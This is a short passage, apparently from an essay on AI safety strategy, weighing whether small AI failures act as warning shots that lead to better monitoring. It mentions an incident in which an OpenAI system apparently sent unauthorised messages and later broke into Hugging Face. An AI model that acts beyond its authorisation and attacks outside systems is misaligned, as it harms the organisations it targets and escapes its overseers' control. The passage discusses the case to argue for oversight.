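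People who prefer to study AI in use could reply that smaller failures will come first and teach us how to prevent larger ones. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and it has led to better monitoring at several companies. Relying on such warnings is reasonable if AI improves gradually. If it improves in sudden jumps, as OpenAI's pretraining did in 2026, the next failure could be much worse than the last. Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. OpenAI had 59 days between the first unauthorised message and the first break-in at Hugging Face, enough time to prevent the attack if the right people had understood what they were seeing.
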